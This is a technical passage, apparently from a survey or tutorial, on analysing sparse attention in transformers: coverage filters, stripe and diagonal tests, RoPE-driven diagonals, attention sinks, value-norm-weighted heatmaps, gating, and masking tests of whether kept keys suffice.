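The table shows the CRA (the weight a mask keeps in its worst row) of Zhu and colleagues' column-and-window masks for three heads. The last column adds a baseline calculated for a head that weights every visible key equally, assuming the paper's usual window of 8% of the text.

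| Columns kept | Layer 0, head 0 | Layer 13, head 0 | Layer 13, head 13 | Flat head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.9% | 80.6% | 98.6% | 13% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 86.3% | 99.0% | 18% |
| 20% | 47.1% | 92.1% | 99.4% | 28% |
| 40% | 71.2% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 48% |
| 80% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88% |

Stripes and a window describe layer 13, head 13 almost completely. They describe layer 13, head 0 fairly well, although reaching 95% coverage takes somewhere between 20% and 40% of the columns. They describe layer 0, head 0 poorly. With 20% of the columns, the mask covers 47% of the weight in its worst row, only 19 percentage points more than it would cover if the head spread its weight evenly.

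It helps to report the coverage of each part alone as well as the combined coverage, which doesn't show whether the columns or the window account for most of it.

Comparing a mask with the best possible mask of the same size also helps. Liu, Yang and colleagues did this in *VecAttention* (2026) for models that process or generate video. They divided each map into regions of one shape, added the regions in order of average weight, and plotted the weight covered against the share of cells dropped. Short vertical segments, each one key wide and 128 queries tall, came closest to the best possible result, which comes from choosing cells individually, and did better than full lines and square blocks.

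Part of that result was inevitable, because a block of 128 × 128 cells consists of 128 such segments, so choosing segments freely can't do worse than choosing blocks. It is more informative that vertical segments covered more weight than horizontal segments of the same size, which means that neighbouring queries in these models tend to attend to the same key. But they often do so for only part of the column, and a few separate segments can look like one continuous stripe on a map shrunk for print.

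### Counting columns and diagonals

A column's keep rate is the number of queries that keep its key, divided by the number that can attend to it. The division is needed because more queries can attend to early keys. *VidLaDA* (2026) notes that in a text of n tokens, n − j + 1 queries can attend to key j. At 61,000 tokens, every query can attend to the first key, but only 1,001 can attend to key 60,000.

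A key can have a high keep rate because every query in one long passage keeps it. You can check whether a stripe runs the full height of the map by splitting the queries that can see the key into ten consecutive groups and calculating the keep rate in each.

For diagonals, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, define an average slash score. For an offset Δ, it is the average weight that queries give to the key Δ places before them:

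slash score(Δ) = average of P(i, i − Δ) over all queries i > Δ

They averaged this over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, leaving out the first four tokens, which are often attention sinks. A head counted as slash-dominant if its score reached 0.1 at some offset. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had such heads at offsets below 5.

They also saw diagonals at offsets above 1,000, with scores of about 0.001. A flat head would score about 0.0004 at an offset of 1,000 in a text of that length, so these diagonals are perhaps three times as heavy as the flat baseline. The diagonals may be real, since they appear in an average over many prompts, but they hold very little of the weight.

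An average of 0.1 can mean that every query puts a tenth of its weight on the same offset, or that a tenth of the queries put all of theirs there. *WavePrune* (2026) separates these cases with a stricter definition, which requires nearly every query to put nearly all its weight on one offset. A histogram of the weights along the diagonal shows which case applies.

We can measure a local window by adding up the weight that each query gives to its w most recent keys, averaging over the queries, and repeating for several values of w.

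### Sparsity without any structure

Random scores can also produce a high sparsity degree, so it is not evidence of stripes, windows or any other arrangement. Suppose every score in a row is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Softmax weights each key in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. This weighting moves the normal curve's centre from 0 to σ² without changing its width, so in a long row half the weight lies on keys with scores above σ².

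The filter keeps every key whose score is above some cut-off t. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The kept keys hold Φ((σ² − t)/σ) of the weight. Setting this equal to α gives t = σ² − σΦ⁻¹(α). The share of keys with scores above t is Φ(−t/σ), so

kept fraction → Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − σ)

Yang and Li state this result as the limit for long rows. At α = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(α) is 1.645, and the filter keeps:

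| σ | Share of keys kept | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 91% |

The two heads that Zhu and colleagues chose at random have sparsity degrees of 41.2% and 97.5%, which correspond to σ of about 1.4 and 3.6. In a real row of 61,000 keys, σ would have to be somewhat higher than 3.6 to produce 97.5% sparsity. At large σ, the limiting formula includes rare, extremely high scores that a row of this length usually lacks, so the filter needs more keys than the formula predicts.

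A real head's scores are not independent draws, but the formula still gives a useful comparison. You can measure the standard deviation of the scores in each row, use it to predict the kept fraction, and compare that with the actual fraction. If they match, the spread of the scores is enough to explain the sparsity. If the filter keeps far fewer keys than predicted, some keys have higher scores than a normal distribution would produce. This comparison does not measure the positions of the kept keys.

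### Shuffling the rows

A shuffle test checks the effect of position directly. It randomly reorders the weights of the visible keys within each row, then filters the map again. This changes where the kept weights fall but not how many each row keeps, so the map's sparsity degree stays the same. Any column or diagonal that stands out more in the real map than in the shuffled maps needs an explanation other than sparsity.

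A shuffled map is not uniform, because the triangle itself favours early columns. Take a head that keeps 760 keys in every row of a 61,000-token map, which is the average for the 97.5% head. After shuffling, query i keeps any given visible key with probability 760/i. For a key j beyond the first 760, the expected number of queries that keep it is

760 × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n) ≈ 760 × ln(n/j)

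With random positions, key 1,000 is kept for about 3,120 of the 60,001 queries that can see it, a keep rate of 5.2%. The rate is 1.7% for key 30,500 and 1.2% for the last keys. It varies fourfold because early keys are visible in short rows, where 760 kept keys are a large share of the total. Dividing by the number of queries that can see a key therefore removes only part of the bias. Short rows also raise the average weight on diagonals close to the main one.

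*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes another bias towards early tokens. It proves that in a model with causal masking, the first tokens become more influential with depth, whatever the text contains. This bias arises as information passes through many layers, so shuffling one head's map neither measures nor removes it.

A full shuffle can also be the wrong comparison for a head with a strong local window. If 500 of the 760 kept keys in each row are among the most recent tokens, shuffling scatters them over the whole row and nearly triples the expected keep rate of distant keys, which hides weak stripes. Shuffling only the keys outside the window is better. The first tokens can also stay in place if they are known sinks.

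### A column test, and why rows are not independent

Suppose key 20,000 in the 760-key head is a heading, and 1,200 of the 41,001 queries that can attend to it keep it. After a full shuffle, the expected number is 760 × ln(61,000/20,000), or about 848. If the rows were independent, the standard deviation would be about 29, which would put the heading 12 standard deviations above chance. Five would be enough to rule out luck, even with 61,000 columns to search.

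But the rows are not independent, because neighbouring queries come from the same passage and often have similar vectors. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a Qwen2.5 head whose queries have a self-similarity of 0.99. SampleAttention relies on this similarity when it uses a sample of rows to choose columns.

Suppose that within each run of 100 queries, either all keep a key or all drop it. The 41,001 queries then amount to about 410 independent choices. The expected count is still 848, but the standard deviation grows tenfold to about 290. That puts the heading's count only 1.2 standard deviations above expectation, and about one key in seven at that position would score as high by chance.

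A shuffle can preserve these runs:

1. Divide the queries into runs of 100. For each run, choose a random distance and move all its kept keys by that distance, wrapping around at the end of the keys that the whole run can see. Keys inside the run stay where they are.
2. Recount the columns, and express each count as a number of standard deviations above its average over the shuffled maps. Record the largest value in the map.
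3. Repeat this 1,000 times. A column in the real map counts as a stripe if its value is higher than the recorded maximum in at least 950 of the shuffled maps.

Using the maximum over all columns accounts for having searched 61,000 of them. Moving a run as a whole also preserves clusters of kept keys, such as the words of one phrase.

The run length is a choice, so the test should be repeated with longer runs. If a column passes with runs of 100 but fails with runs of 500, it may be a segment a few hundred queries tall rather than a full stripe. A column that passes at every reasonable length is a real stripe in that text.

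The same test works for diagonals, with slash scores in place of column counts.

### Other names for the shapes

*MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses three names that many later papers have adopted. An A-shape head attends to the first tokens and a local window. A vertical-slash head attends to certain columns and diagonals, whose positions change with the prompt. A block-sparse head attends to scattered clusters of cells. The stripes, windows and extra diagonals of Zhu and colleagues all fit within the vertical-slash pattern.

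Jiang and colleagues labelled more than 90% of heads as vertical-slash, but this is weak evidence that so many heads have the pattern. They compared masks that needed similar amounts of compute and gave each head the one that best reproduced its output, so even a head with random attention would have received a label. The search also included four versions of the vertical-slash mask but only one of each of the others, and it used a single prompt, an artificial retrieval task of 30,000 tokens.

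The labels suited their purpose of choosing a fast mask for each head. To support a claim about structure, the search would also need a "none of these" option for heads where the best mask does no better on the real rows than on shuffled ones.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well columns chosen for one prompt cover the attention on another. In a 128K-token map, the top 4,096 columns held 96.8% of the attention, and the same column positions held 83.7% on a different prompt. They present this drop of about 13 points as evidence that attention changes with the input. But most of the coverage remained, so much of the attention must go to positions that matter in both texts, such as the first few tokens.

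Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in two later models. The heaviest 128-token block of keys was either the first block or the most recent one in 91.3% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 98.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. By this measure, most heads look closer to an A-shape than to a general vertical-slash pattern. The two results are compatible, because a head can put most of its weight on the ends of the text and still have lighter stripes in between.

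The vocabulary also depends on the kind of data. *MMInference* (2025) adds a grid pattern for models that read both images and text.

### What causes diagonals

Much of the recent work on what causes these patterns concerns rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which many current models use to represent word order. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. When the head takes the dot product of a query and a key, their rotations partly cancel, so the result depends on the difference between their positions and not on the positions themselves.

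If all queries pointed in the same direction, and all keys did too, the score would depend only on distance:

score(i, j) = Σ Aₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

Here θₗ is the rotation speed of pair l, and Aₗ and φₗ are constants. At some distances the cosines reinforce each other, and every query gives a high score to the keys at those distances. This produces diagonals that do not depend on the meaning of the text.

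Cheng and colleagues found that slash-dominant heads come close to this condition. In each of their three models, a single direction accounted for an average of more than 90% of the squared size of the queries or of the keys in these heads, and for less in other heads. Switching off the rotation weakened the diagonals most when applied to a few of the fastest pairs and least when applied to the slowest.

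They also replaced the prompts with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The diagonals remained, and most slash-dominant heads kept at least half their original score. This is a useful control for any diagonal that passes a shuffle test. A diagonal that remains on random tokens is a real property of the head, but it doesn't show that the model has found a relation between two parts of the text.

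Some maps have several parallel diagonals at equal distances. Yang and colleagues explain the spacing by one pair of numbers in the keys that is much larger than the others and dominates the score. The diagonals then repeat each time that pair completes a full turn:

spacing = 2π × c^(2m/d)

In this formula, m is the pair's index, d is the number of entries in a key, and c is the RoPE base. Researchers tested the formula on keys from a Qwen2.5 head with a single diagonal. When they moved the dominant pair to a faster-rotating position, parallel diagonals appeared. With c = 1,000,000 and d = 128, the formula gives a spacing of about 10 tokens for m = 2 and 18 for m = 5. Lowering the base to 100,000 brought the diagonals closer together, as the formula predicts.

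Repetitive text can also produce regular spacing. Yang and colleagues describe a "seasonal" pattern that appears when the queries and keys themselves repeat, as they might in code or tables. Changing the length of the lines in the prompt should show whether the spacing comes from the text or from RoPE alone, because only spacing that comes from the text will change.

*VSPrefill* also attributes diagonals to RoPE and reports that they appear at the same distant offsets in several heads of Qwen3-4B's first layer. Those heads share one set of keys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement between unrelated heads would be.

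RoPE can't be the whole explanation, because vertical and diagonal lines also appear in models that don't use it. Jiang and colleagues found them in a T5-style model, where tokens can attend in both directions, and cite earlier work that found them in BERT.

### What causes stripes, and what looks random

A key that scores highly with many queries is enough to produce a stripe. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) isolates this effect by adding a number to each key's score. The number is calculated from the key's token alone, so it is the same for every query. Raising it by 2.3 multiplies the key's weight by about ten relative to every other key, in every row where the key isn't masked. After training, the added number came close to the key's average ordinary score, especially in deeper layers. A large part of a stripe can therefore come from the key itself, whatever the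 query.

Yang and colleagues give a related explanation for ordinary RoPE models. If the queries change little from token to token, and a slowly rotating pair of dimensions dominates the score, a key that scores highly once will keep scoring highly over a long stretch of text. Neither mechanism requires the key to hold global information, though Zhu and colleagues suggested that it does. Whether it does depends on the key's value vector, which the map doesn't show.

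Yang and colleagues found that when queries change sharply from one token to the next, the maps have scattered bright cells and no stable lines. They associate these maps with retrieval heads, which attend to relevant passages anywhere in the text. Such a head selects keys by content, but it can look random in a test for columns and diagonals because the relevant key differs for each query. Detecting this pattern requires grouping keys by content instead of position. For example, one could count how often a kept key is an earlier occurrence of the query's token, and compare that with the count in shuffled rows.

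## What attention weights leave out: value vectors and attention sinks

The coverage filter uses only the attention weights, not the value vectors they multiply, so two heads with the same filtered map can lose very different amounts of output when the filter drops the smallest weights.

### The exact error from dropping the tail

Let p be the total weight of the kept set, so p is at least α. Let μ_kept be the average of the kept value vectors, weighted by attention, and μ_tail the same average over the tail. The head's output O is then

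O = p × μ_kept + (1 − p) × μ_tail

Suppose we drop the tail and rescale the kept weights to sum to 1 again. The new output is μ_kept, which differs from the old one by

μ_kept − O = (1 − p) × (μ_kept − μ_tail)

Yang and Li prove this identity, as do Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*. If the two averages are equal, the error is zero however much weight the tail holds. The error is largest when both averages are long and point in opposite directions. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so the error is at most 2(1 − p) times the largest norm (length) of any value vector. At α = 0.95, the error is at most a tenth of that norm.

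Without rescaling, the error is the missing term, (1 − p) × μ_tail, so the bound loses its factor of 2. Lin and colleagues use this form of the bound for Twilight. Rescaling can still be more accurate for some rows, despite its larger worst-case error. If all keys had the same value vector, for example, rescaling would give the exact output, while the unscaled sum would be too short by a fraction of 1 − p.

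Tzachristas and colleagues also compare the weights before and after the cut, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Dropping the tail removes 1 − p of the weight and rescaling adds the same amount to the kept keys, so the distance is exactly 1 − p. Another common measure, the KL divergence of the rescaled weights from the originals, is −log p, because every kept weight grows by the same factor of 1/p. The two are therefore linked by an exact formula:

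total variation = 1 − e^(−KL)

At α = 0.95, the total variation is at most 0.05 and the KL divergence is at most 0.051. Both depend only on p, so neither guarantees anything about the output beyond what the coverage threshold already does.

Bounds that use the value vectors can be tighter. Tzachristas and colleagues show that the error is at most 1 − p times the largest distance between a kept value vector and a dropped one. It is also at most √((1 − p)/p) times the spread of the value vectors, which is their attention-weighted root-mean-square distance from the output. When p is 0.95, this second bound is 0.23 times the spread, which is tighter than the simple bound if the spread is less than about 0.44 times the largest norm.

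### A small error in a small output

All of these bounds are absolute, so they can be large relative to a small output. For example, a row might have a sink with a weight of 0.92 and a value vector of norm 0.05, and ten other keys, each with a weight of 0.008 and a value vector of norm 1. If all eleven value vectors point the same way, the sink contributes 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.046 to the output and the other ten keys contribute 0.080, for a total of 0.126.

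At α = 0.90, the filter keeps only the sink. The dropped keys hold 8% of the weight but supply 63% of the output. Raising the threshold helps slowly:

| α | Keys kept | Weight dropped | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | sink only | 8.0% | 63% |
| 0.95 | sink and 4 others | 4.8% | 38% |
| 0.98 | sink and 8 others | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.99 | sink and 9 others | 0.8% | 6% |

The last column uses unscaled weights. Rescaling only reduces the loss at α = 0.90 from 63% to 60%. The simple bound holds here, but it allows an error of 2 × 0.08 × 1 = 0.16, which is more than the whole output.

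If five of the ten value vectors are reversed so that they cancel the other five, the weights, norms and map stay the same, but the output is only the sink's 0.046. Dropping all ten keys without rescaling the remaining weights then leaves the output unchanged. So the same kept set can preserve the output completely or lose most of it, depending on the directions of the value vectors, which the map doesn't show.

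Yang and Li tested whether other vectors could replace the tail's contribution in five language models. They kept 64 keys per row of a 4K-token text, added substitutes for the missing tail, and measured the error on a scale where the true tail sum gives 0 and adding nothing gives 1. A random vector of the right length gave an average error of 1.41, about what a vector of that length at right angles to the missing tail would give (√2). The tail from a different document gave 1.44, so it was about as unhelpful as a random vector. These errors are relative to the missing tail, so they don't show how large the tail was compared with the output.

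### Two kinds of sink behind the same stripe

The sink in the worked example adds little, but other sinks with the same kind of stripe add a great deal. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In a no-op, named after the computer instruction that does nothing, queries attend to a key with a near-zero value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to those tokens. In a broadcast, the key has a value vector of ordinary size, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

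A strong sink can produce a near-zero output only if its value vector is short, because the other keys have too little weight to cancel a long one. If the sink holds 90% of the weight and the output is exactly zero, the sink's value norm is at most a ninth of the largest value norm among the other keys.

Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell the cases apart:

- **The value-norm ratio** is the norm of the sink's value vector divided by the typical norm of the other tokens' value vectors. In one of their counts, a ratio of 0.2 or less marks a no-op and 0.5 or more a broadcast, with anything in between left unclassified.
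- **The stable rank** applies to the matrix whose rows are the head's outputs for all tokens. It is the sum of the squared entries divided by the square of the largest singular value. It equals 1 if every row is a multiple of the same vector, as in a pure broadcast, and is larger if the outputs vary in direction.

They first trained small models on tasks that require each behaviour. In the no-op task, some tokens had to pass through a head unchanged. Those tokens put 99.3% of their weight on the sink, whose value norm was about 1/125 of an ordinary one. Setting the sink's value vector to zero made no difference. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500, although every attention weight stayed the same.

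In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to copy the content of one source token to all positions. Both layers put more than 90% of their weight on the source, so both had a strong stripe. The researchers replaced the source's value vector with one from another input. In the second layer, this shifted the model's output towards the other input's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the expected change. In the first layer the similarity was only 0.16, so only the second layer's stripe was directly delivering the content. However, zeroing the first layer's sink still ruined the result.

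Both kinds of sink also appear in pretrained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, a large model of this type, no-op sinks occur mostly in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. Sinks are specific to certain heads. In the smaller DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

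To check that the measurements reflect what the sinks do, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks and recorded the effect on the final layer's patch representations:

| Change | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | little effect | large effect |
| Use the sink's value vector from another image | little effect | fairly small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector | large effect | large effect |
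| Remove attention to it and rescale the rest | large effect | large effect |

The last row matters for anyone who plans to mask sinks. Masking a no-op sink does harm even though the sink contributes nothing, because its weight moves to keys with ordinary value vectors and the head starts producing output it didn't produce before.

If another image's value vector works almost as well, as in the second row, the sink adds much the same vector whatever the image contains. A broadcast stripe with an ordinary value norm and a stable rank near 1 may therefore carry global information, as Zhu and colleagues suggested, or only add a constant. Swapping in the value vector from another text would help distinguish these cases. Fesser and colleagues tested pretrained models only for vision, where tokens can attend in both directions, so the proportions of the two kinds may differ in language models.

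### Sinks in vision-language models

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models (VLMs) on questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention for the image and lay outside the object in question. Seven models had substantial sinks. The table shows, for the layer where the sinks were strongest, how much attention they took and how large their contribution was compared with the head's whole output.

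| Model | Image sinks' share of attention within the image | Norm of image sinks' contribution, relative to output | Norm of text sink's contribution, relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
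| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the first four models, image sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output norm. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction (cosine similarity of 0.98 or more).

The gap between those columns exaggerates the effect, because the attention share counts only the image, whereas the output also includes the text. In these four models, the text sink (the first token of the prompt) alone took 40% to 57% of the question's attention on average over the layers studied, so the image sinks' share of all attention was much lower than the table suggests. The size of the image sinks' value vectors is better evidence, since their norms were less than a tenth of the median for image tokens.

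The text sink's value vector was about as short, yet it supplied 0.38 to 0.66 of the output norm. This suggests that these heads had small outputs. A vector can make up much of a head's output and still add very little to the model.

Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys of the image sinks so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. In the same four models, the attention moved mostly to the text sink, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the predicted probabilities for the first answer token hardly changed. The answers stayed almost the same even though the attention maps changed a lot. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but it was there for 16% to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model.

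Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, and in those layers the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. The image sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output. In Gemma-4-E2B, removing their contribution leaves an output almost at right angles to the original. When the researchers shrank the images to fit the whole prompt inside the window, attention to the strongest image token fell by a factor of three to five, and much of the question's attention went to the text before the image instead. Shrinking the images also removed detail, so the window may not explain the whole change.

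### Weighting a heatmap by value norms

One remedy is to multiply each attention weight by the norm of the key's value vector before drawing the map. The idea dates back at least to *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020), in which Kobayashi and colleagues used vector norms to analyse transformers. It is better to take the norm after the head's output projection, the matrix that converts the head's output into an addition to the model's running representation of a token. The norm then measures the vector the model adds.

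The norm depends only on the key, so weighting by it multiplies each column of the map by a constant. A 61,000-token map needs only 61,000 extra numbers per head. Adding the norm's logarithm to the key's score before the softmax has the same effect, except that the softmax also rescales each row to sum to 1. A program can therefore add these logarithms to the scores and run the ordinary coverage filter on the result.

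In the row with the sink of weight 0.92, the norm-weighted entries are 0.046 for the sink and 0.008 for each of the other ten keys. Filtering these entries at a threshold of 0.90 keeps the sink and nine of the other keys, while the ordinary filter kept only the sink. The remaining key supplies 6% of the output.

Without rescaling, the error is now at most 1 − α times the sum of the norm-weighted entries. If all the vectors point the same way, that sum equals the norm of the output, so the relative error is at most 1 − α. If they partly cancel, the sum is larger than that norm, and the bound on the relative error is looser.

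The filter can fail completely when value vectors cancel. Suppose three keys have value vectors of norm 1 and weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The first two vectors are exact opposites, so the third supplies the entire output. At α = 0.95, the filter keeps the first two keys and drops the third. Weighting by norm doesn't change this because the norms are equal. Real heads have some cancellation. The ratio of 1.20 for Gemma-4-12B is above 1 because the other keys partly cancel what the sinks add.

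One could instead measure how far each contribution points in the direction of the output. These amounts add up exactly to the output's norm, but some are negative, so a running total can pass the threshold and then fall below it. A coverage filter doesn't work on such a row, but a map with separate colours for positive and negative contributions does.

Norms also don't show whether a vector carries information about the text. A broadcast sink that does will get a strong stripe on a norm-weighted map, but so will one that adds the same vector for every input. Adding an identical vector to every token doesn't change the differences between tokens, as Fesser and colleagues point out. Later layers may also make no use of a large vector or depend on a small one, which only a masking test can reveal.

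A practical compromise is to draw the ordinary and norm-weighted heatmaps side by side, filtered at the same threshold. A stripe that disappears from the norm-weighted map is probably a no-op. If the stripe remains, the sink's value-norm ratio and the stable rank of the head's output are worth giving in the caption.

### Why sinks form

No-op sinks are usually explained by the softmax, which makes every row sum to 1. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, when a query has no relevant key, its weight still has to go somewhere and collects on a few uninformative tokens. Results from Fesser and colleagues' small models support this explanation. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed no update, and they also formed when the task required only a partial reduction of the update.

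This account explains why a sink would be useful to a model, but not how the model produces one. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the mechanism in the smallest version of GPT-2. The model adds a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a key raises or lowers that key's score by the same amount for every query. They found that this amount is unusually large for the first position. The model's first layer turns the position's encoding into a vector with a few very large entries, and the matrix that produces the keys links those entries to the query bias.

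They tested each part by changing it while the model ran on 300 inputs of 40 tokens. The table shows the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position.

| Change | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's encoding | 0.017 |
| Swap the first two positions' encodings as processed by the first layer | 0.035 |
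| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Disable three key-matrix columns at the very large entries | 0.367 |
| Disable three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position, not the word there, since removing the word's embedding had almost no effect. The query bias is only part of the cause, since 45% of the weight remained without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without a query bias, or without this kind of position encoding, still develop sinks. Each part is therefore necessary for the full effect in GPT-2 but not for sinks in general, and different architectures probably produce sinks through different mechanisms.

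In the vision-language models, the direction of a token's key determined whether it attracted attention. Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the same key as the text sink, and those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%, after a correction for one model whose image keys all had an unusual offset. These experiments, on four models and 20 images, show what makes a token attract attention but not why training produces such keys.

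### What gated attention changes

If sinks exist because a head has no other way to do nothing, giving it another way should make them unnecessary. A gate does this by multiplying each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token that receives the output. When these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of its attention weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite the gated language models of Qiu and colleagues (2025) among the few architectures with little or no sink.

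Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with and without gates, and counted a sink whenever at least 90% of a head's queries put at least half their weight on the same key. Gating cut no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Image classification accuracy was about the same, at 60.2% without gates and 61.0% with them.

Even the higher count is small, since only about 1% of the 368 heads in the examined layers had a broadcast sink on a typical image. The fall in no-op sinks also depends on the counting rule. If every query must give the key at least half its weight, the ungated model has only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gating has almost none to remove. Under this stricter rule, broadcast sinks still rise with gating, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Each version of the model was trained only once, so we don't know how much these counts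 vary by chance.

The researchers also gave the gated model a separate route for sending one shared vector to all tokens, and penalised attention for doing the same thing. Broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image. That model also started training with its layers scaled differently, so the new route may not explain the whole drop. Even so, the results suggest that stripes in a gated model are more likely to be broadcasts than no-ops, at least in vision.

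Attention maps also leave out the effect of gates. As with a learned sink, a row can look crisp even though the head adds almost nothing for that token. Each entry of the output has its own gate value, so there is no single value to report for a row. A strip beside the map can instead show the norm of each row's output after the gate divided by its norm before. In a norm-weighted map of a gated model, the program should apply the gate to the value vectors before taking their norms. Because the gate differs from row to row, each key then needs a separate norm for each row.

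## Testing whether the kept keys are enough

A masking test reruns the model with some attention cells removed and measures what changes. The result reflects the value vectors and what later layers do with a head's output, which a heatmap doesn't show.

For a filtered map, the test needs four runs on the same prompt:

1. Run the model normally, and record its output and the kept set of every row.
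2. Run it with only the kept cells.
3. Run it with only the tail.
4. Run it with a random set of keys in each row, as large as that row's kept set. Repeat this with several random draws.

Another useful check is to run the code with a mask that keeps every cell. If the output differs from the normal run, the masking code has a bug or does the arithmetic differently.

The second run tests whether the kept keys are sufficient, and the third tests whether they are necessary. If a document gives a date twice, for example, a head may put nearly all its weight on one mention, but that mention isn't necessary if the model can still answer from the other.

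| Kept keys only | Tail only | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| works | fails | The kept keys are sufficient, and the tail can't replace them |
| works | works | The kept keys are sufficient but not necessary |
| fails | fails | The output needs keys from both sets |
| fails | works | The output depends on keys that the filter dropped |

A failed tail run shows that the model relies on something in the kept set, but it doesn't show which key. Testing a single stripe requires removing only that stripe.

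Attention sinks can distort both comparisons. A random set of 760 keys from a row of 30,500 includes the first token only 2.5% of the time, and removing a sink can damage the output even if its value vector is close to zero. The random run may therefore fail just because it lacks the sink. The comparisons are fairer if every mask includes the same sinks and local window, and only the remaining keys vary.

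A mask based only on position is another useful control. Deshmukh and colleagues tested one that keeps the first four tokens and a local window of 30% of the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.4 on LongBench with this mask and 45.9 with full attention. Their own method, Kascade, finds the heaviest keys in five layers and reuses them in the layers between. It scored 45.0 with only 10% of the keys, so the choice of keys mattered more than their number.

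### Whether to rescale the remaining weights

Setting the scores of removed cells to minus infinity before the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Zeroing the removed cells' weights after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so the row sums to less than 1.

*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a third option, which replaces the tail with an average:

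output = (1 − q) × a + q × u

Here a is the average of the kept value vectors, weighted by the rescaled attention weights, u is the unweighted average of the dropped value vectors, and q is the weight given to the tail. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary rescaling. Otherwise q can be the row's true tail weight or a constant measured in advance on other texts.

Suppose that, for one entry of the output, the kept average is 1.0. The tail holds 5% of the weight, with a weighted average of 3.0 and a plain average of 2.8. Full attention gives 0.95 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 1.10. Rescaling gives 1.00, leaving the weights alone gives 0.95, and replacing the tail with its plain average gives 1.09.

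The replacement is the most accurate in this example, but it uses the value vector of every dropped token. If the model works with it, this shows only that the kept keys plus an average of the rest are enough, not that the kept keys are enough alone.

Rescaling matters most in the tail run. At α = 0.95, the tail holds at most 5% of the weight, so rescaling multiplies each tail weight by at least 20. The head may then produce outputs that it never normally produces. Without rescaling, the head adds very little, and a failure may only show that the model needs some output from the head. Since either version can mislead, it is best to report both.

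### Which heads, layers and rows to mask

Masking the dropped keys in one head at a time gives weak evidence that the kept keys are enough, because hundreds of other heads can still attend to the whole text and may carry the same information. Masking the dropped keys in every head at once is a stricter test, but a failure doesn't show which head caused it.

Many tests also exempt the early layers. Deshmukh and colleagues leave the first layer unmasked, and Rosser and colleagues leave the first three. Attention is unusually spread out in these layers, so the tests skip the heads most likely to fail.

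Some tests make all heads in a layer share one set of keys. In a version of Kascade that does this, the score on the AIME-24 mathematics problems fell from 47.9 to 41.3 with one model and from 70.4 to 65.8 with another. On LongBench, sharing raised the scores slightly. A shared set can therefore score higher or lower than the sets from each head's own map, depending on the task.

The choice of which rows to mask can affect the result, though it is easy to overlook. Many speed-up methods process the prompt with full attention and mask only the rows of generated tokens, so the prompt's tokens have already exchanged information without restriction. Deshmukh and colleagues ran Quest, the page-selection method mentioned earlier, in this way. It scored 44.4 on LongBench, close to the 45.9 of full attention, but only 7.5 on AIME-24, where full attention scored 50.4. LongBench answers are short,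 so the mask affected few rows. On AIME-24, the full-attention model wrote an average of 11,300 tokens per problem.

### Freezing or recomputing the kept set

Masking keys in one layer changes the input to the next layer, which changes that layer's queries and keys. The keys kept from the normal run may then account for less than 95% of the new attention weight.

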